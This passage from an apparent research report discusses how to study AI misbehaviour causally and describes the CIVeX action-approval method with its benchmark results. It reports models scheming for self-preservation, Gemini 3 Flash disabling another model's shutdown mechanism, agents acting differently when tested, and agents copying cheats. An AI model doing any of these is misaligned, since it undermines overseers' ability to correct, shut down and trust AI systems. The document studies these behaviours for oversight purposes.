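Randomisation shows what caused a behaviour in the test, but the same cause may be rare or weak elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their precautions against circular analysis do not address this, because they still built their scenarios to produce bad behaviour.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research in which scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts lacked language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Such language hardly ever appeared in the prompts that businesses use. This suggests that after finding a cause in the laboratory, it is useful to measure how common it is in practice.

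Even so, some laboratory results remain relevant. The same article reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled a mechanism for shutting down another AI model it had worked well with, even though the prompts contained no such language.

Gerson and Aditya recommend scenarios that could plausibly occur, with clear instructions and no ready-made excuse for misbehaving. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest studying milder misbehaviour that occurs more often, so that researchers don't have to contrive a scenario to see it. However, minor misconduct may have different causes from serious sabotage.

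### CIVeX: checking effects instead of reasons

An overseer who has to approve an agent's next action may care more about the action's effects than about the agent's reasons for it. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) uses causal models to assess those effects. For example, an agent may propose a change to a database because past records associate that change with good results. If engineers made the change mainly on systems that were already doing well, the records will mislead the agent.

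CIVeX starts from a causal graph that somebody has approved, and checks whether the available data and the graph are enough to estimate the action's effect. It then gives one of four verdicts:

- **Execute:** the effect can be estimated, even a cautious estimate is good enough, and the cost is acceptable.
- **Reject:** the cautious estimate is too low, or the cost is too high.
- **Experiment:** the data cannot settle the effect, but the action is cheap and reversible enough to try.
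- **Abstain:** the data cannot settle the effect, and trying the action is too risky.

In Rovai's example, an agent wants to add an index to a database table to speed it up. The causal graph includes two common causes of indexing and speed: the number of queries and the number of writes. After adjusting for both, CIVeX estimates that the index would save 3.10 milliseconds, with a cautious lower bound of 2.85, and approves the change. If the graph also contained a hidden common cause, CIVeX would request an experiment or abstain.

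Rovai tested it on 1,890 simulated cases. In 840 of them, a hidden confounder made helpful actions look harmful and harmful ones look helpful. The table shows results for those 840 cases. The score rewards good actions and correct refusals.

| Method | Cases where it executed a harmful action | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the effect | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | 1.0% | 1.82 |
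| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0% | 1.65 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 0.99 |
| A fixed policy rule that ignores the graph | 28.3% | −0.27 |

CIVeX executed no harmful actions in the other 1,050 cases either, but its caution lowered its score to 2.29. The fixed rule made no mistakes in those cases and scored 2.90.

The result in the table depends entirely on the experiments. Without them, CIVeX scored 0.99, the same as refusing everything. The simulator supplied perfect randomised trials on demand, which a real company's systems would not.

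Rovai proves that, at the usual setting, the chance of executing a harmful action is at most 5% if four conditions hold: the graph is correct, the data include comparable cases with and without the action, the statistical estimate is sound, and one case does not affect another. Agents that copy each other's work, as Vaid's did, could easily violate the last condition.

An incorrect graph is the larger worry. Rovai tested wrong graphs by treating some measured confounders as hidden, and CIVeX appropriately became more cautious. Leaving a confounder out altogether would be more dangerous, because CIVeX would then approve actions based on a biased estimate. Even with a perfect graph, CIVeX would approve a beneficial action that an agent proposed for a bad reason.

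### Matching the experiment to the question

| Question | Intervention | What the result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent protecting itself? | Randomise a threat of replacement by a successor that will do the same work | whether the threat changes the behaviour | whether the agent values survival or is following a familiar story |
| Did it misunderstand its instructions? | State which instruction takes priority | whether the behaviour depends on the ambiguity | whether the instruction outweighs another motive |
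| Does it copy cheating because the system approves? | Change only the label on the same code | how much approval adds | why some agents copy rejected cheats |
| Does it behave differently in tests? | Randomise a note announcing a test | the effect of the announcement | what the agent suspects without the note |
| Will its proposed action help? | Try the action on randomly chosen cases | the action's average effect | why the agent proposed it |
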